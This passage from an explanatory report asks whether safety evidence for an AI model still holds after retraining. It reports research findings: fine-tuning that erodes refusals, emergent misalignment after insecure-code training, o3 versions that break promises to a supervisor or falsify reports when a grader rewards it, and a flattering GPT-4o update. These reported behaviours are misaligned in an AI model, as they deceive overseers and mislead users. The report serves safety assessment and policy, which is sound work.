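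A much larger experiment shows when this happens. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, all on harmless data. They counted refusals as weakened if the model complied with at least 10 percentage points more of the harmful test requests than before, and 84 versions crossed that line. For 120 of the versions, they used LoRA, a light method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. Each of these had 200 training steps on 1,600 examples, but the results depended heavily on the data:

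| Training data | Versions | Refusals weakened |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions and coding requests | 72 | 63 |
| School mathematics and medical exam questions | 48 | 3 |

Llama-3.1-8B began to explain how to rob a bank after training on Alpaca, but still refused after the same number of steps on mathematics problems. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, did more damage than training an add-on. It raised the share of harmful requests Llama-3.1-8B complied with from 0.7% to between 53% and 84%.

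These counts show roughly how far an assessor can rely on the previous version's safety tests. If "no worse" is taken loosely to mean "less than 10 points worse", 94% of the versions trained on mathematics or exam questions were no worse, compared with about 12% of those trained on instructions. At 12%, the old refusal tests are close to worthless, as the top row of the earlier table suggests. A maker that mixed safety examples into the training data could reasonably expect better odds. The researchers also chose these datasets for study, so the counts aren't a survey of real updates.

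The pattern has exceptions. Refusal rates fell by 23 to 35 points in all three mathematics versions of OLMo-2-13B. Repeating the same training with a different random seed changed compliance by up to 26 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses after training Llama-3.1-8B on the same mathematics problems that left its refusals intact in the larger study. The two studies trained and scored their models differently, so a maker can't assume that data that was safe in another maker's training process will be safe in its own. *RefusalGuard* also presents a training method that kept much more of the model's safety on this data, though in other experiments models trained this way learned the new task somewhat less well.

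Whether an update seems to make a model safer or less safe can depend on the measure. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares a score for harmful answers with a score for compliance. For a small Llama model, harmful answers became rarer between the first and fifth rounds of training, while compliance rose overall. The same update could therefore affect a certificate based on refusals differently from one based on harmless answers.

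### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Losing refusals makes a model easier to misuse, but some narrow training also makes a model misbehave when nobody asks it to. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code, began to say that AI should enslave humans and to give violent advice in reply to ordinary questions. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to a set of selected questions were misaligned, compared with none before fine-tuning. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues call this effect "emergent misalignment".

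The control experiments matter most for an assessor. Training on secure code didn't cause misalignment, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. These changes would look almost identical in a release note. The misaligned models also typically still refused explicitly harmful requests, so repeating the old refusal test would have given a reassuring result.

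Later work confirmed the effect, but only in some models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned on insecure code both times, and three more did so once. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided a measurable effect while the model kept at least 90% of the coding skill it was meant to learn. Betley and colleagues are more doubtful about early stopping because, in their experiments with a smaller model, the skill kept improving after misalignment appeared. The last safe point in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs varied from step 8 to step 36 out of 40, so a maker has to find it by testing.

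Good safety results before fine-tuning did not protect models from becoming misaligned afterwards. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models with different early training, some of which started with much lower rates of misalignment. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more. Safety tests of an old version are therefore weak evidence about the next one, because they don't measure how well the model's behaviour withstands further training.

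In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and dangerous advice. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained on the same prompts with good answers, which caused almost no misalignment. Evidence that a model doesn't volunteer harmful advice may therefore survive harmless fine-tuning better than evidence that it refuses harmful requests. But models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways, so an unchanged overall rate doesn't show that every kind of behaviour stayed the same.

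Attempts to fix a model's misbehaviour can make re-testing harder. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of three methods that developers use against emergent misalignment. The methods reduced the misbehaviour but left some that appeared only in particular contexts, including harmless ones. A standard test without those contexts would miss it.

### Four versions from one training run

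A maker might expect fewer surprises when it continues the training that produced the current version. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. In that run, an automatic grader scored the model's work. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

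The researchers wanted to know whether the model did what its developers intended or what it expected the grader to reward. The two can look identical, because a good grader rewards the intended behaviour. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish a coding task.

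| Version | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second task, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result. The late version also followed the grader more than the early one did in tests of harmless coding habits, such as the choice of quotation marks. That increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

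The later version's honesty depended much more than the early one's on what the documents said about the grader, and with one set of documents it broke its promise less often than the early version did. The later version could therefore score better on an honesty test in which it expects a reward for honesty, even though its good behaviour would be less likely to last once nobody was grading it. This makes even a direct comparison of old and new versions on the same test less reliable.

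The evidence comes from a single training run, and neither version was the product that OpenAI released. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. They did check the method on models with known habits. One, which others had trained to cheat on coding tests, shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

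### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known real case involved an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks. It scored well on automated tests, went through safety evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and decided to go ahead. The user trial was a poor safeguard against this fault because people tend to like being flattered.

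OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company concluded that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery. It had expected the update to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from users' reactions that the model was too flattering, and it changed the model's instructions to reduce this. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI could withdraw the update quickly because the safety evidence for the previous version still applied to that version. It then promised to add tests for flattery and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the scores look good.

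In Littlewood and colleagues' terms, OpenAI was too confident that the new version was no worse than the old one. Its tests didn't sample the failure that mattered, so more trials of the same kind would not have helped.

### When the rules require a new assessment

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models use the amount of computation. A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties for the modification if its training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If it can't find out that figure, it uses a third of $10^{23}$ operations, or a third of $10^{25}$ for models that pose a "systemic risk". Further training by the original provider counts as part of the same model's life, so the question of a new model doesn't arise. (The AI Act's separate rule on substantial modification concerns high-risk systems.)

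Cao and colleagues' versions fall far below this threshold. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, that took about $7 \times 10^{23}$ operations, a third of which is $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. Fine-tuning on 1,600 examples of perhaps 200 tokens each takes about $1.5 \times 10^{16}$ operations, roughly 16 million times fewer than that third. Deliberately making a model unsafe takes even less compute. In the 2023 experiments, five training steps on ten harmful examples raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers from 0.3% to 50%.

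The threshold is still a defensible way to decide who has a provider's duties. A company can work out in advance whether it meets the threshold, and thousands of small firms avoid the paperwork required of a model developer. However, the threshold is not evidence that smaller modifications are safe.

Developers' own frameworks have also used computation to decide when to evaluate a model again, but mainly to catch new dangerous abilities. They often use "effective compute", which counts better training methods as extra computation. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, called for evaluations at every doubling. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for one at every sixfold increase or after three months of progress in fine-tuning, and Anthropic's policy of the same year set the trigger at a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. OpenAI's 2025 revision added a trigger for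 significant deployment changes, such as releasing a model's weights, that make an earlier report no longer applicable.

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to letting safety evidence carry over from one model to another. A provider can skip some assessment work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed in full. To qualify, the model must score no worse on light tests of the relevant risk, and the provider must know of no difference in its design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would raise that risk.

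| Rule | What triggers more assessment | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines | More than a third of the original computation | Refusals lost in a few training steps |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Sixfold effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning | Losses between those points |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | Losses between those points |
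| OpenAI, 2025 | A new frontier model, or a significant change in deployment | Changes that seem minor, such as the GPT-4o update |
| EU code of practice | A model not shown to be similarly safe | Faults that the light tests don't cover |

### What predicts lost safety best

Training computation is the weakest available predictor. Cao and colleagues' 120 LoRA versions all had the same number of training steps, so step count couldn't distinguish the 66 that lost refusals from the 54 that kept them. Computation isn't fully reliable for predicting abilities either. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as 1,000 times more training computation would have.

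The type of change is a much better predictor. A rule that instruction data weakens refusals, while mathematics and exam questions do not, would have been right for 108 of the 120 versions. But it would be less accurate on new data, because the relevant types are hard to define in advance. For example, secure and insecure code are both coding data, and the thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update looked like a sensible way to learn what users want.

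Measuring the new version's behaviour is the best guide, but only to the behaviour measured. Measurements inside the model may help to find problems sooner. Cao and colleagues trained a simple detector to separate harmful from harmless requests using the original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. The more a version's refusals had weakened, the less the detector separated the two groups when it read the activity just before the answer begins (a rank correlation of −0.87). The overall amount of internal change was less informative, because that activity shifted a lot even in versions that kept their refusals. In the runs that ended with weaker refusals, about half of the separation had disappeared after 25 of the 200 steps, when compliance had made less than half of its eventual rise. A maker could use this as an early warning, though running the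 refusal test is also quick.

The assessor can use the type of change to decide which old results to distrust first and which new tests to add, such as a test for flattery when the system is trained on users' ratings. Whether the new version goes into service should then depend on its own test results. Old results can stand in for new ones mainly where the change can't affect the behaviour being tested, as when the retina software gets a new report layout. A language model uses the same weights for every task, so retraining can affect most of its behaviour.

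The test itself carries over more reliably. Fibresolve's maker, for example, reused data from the patients in its original trial. The maker of a language model can reuse a set of prompts, with experts' judgments of what counts as a dangerous answer, across many versions, as long as it keeps the set out of the training data and adds new cases when people find new ways for the model to fail.
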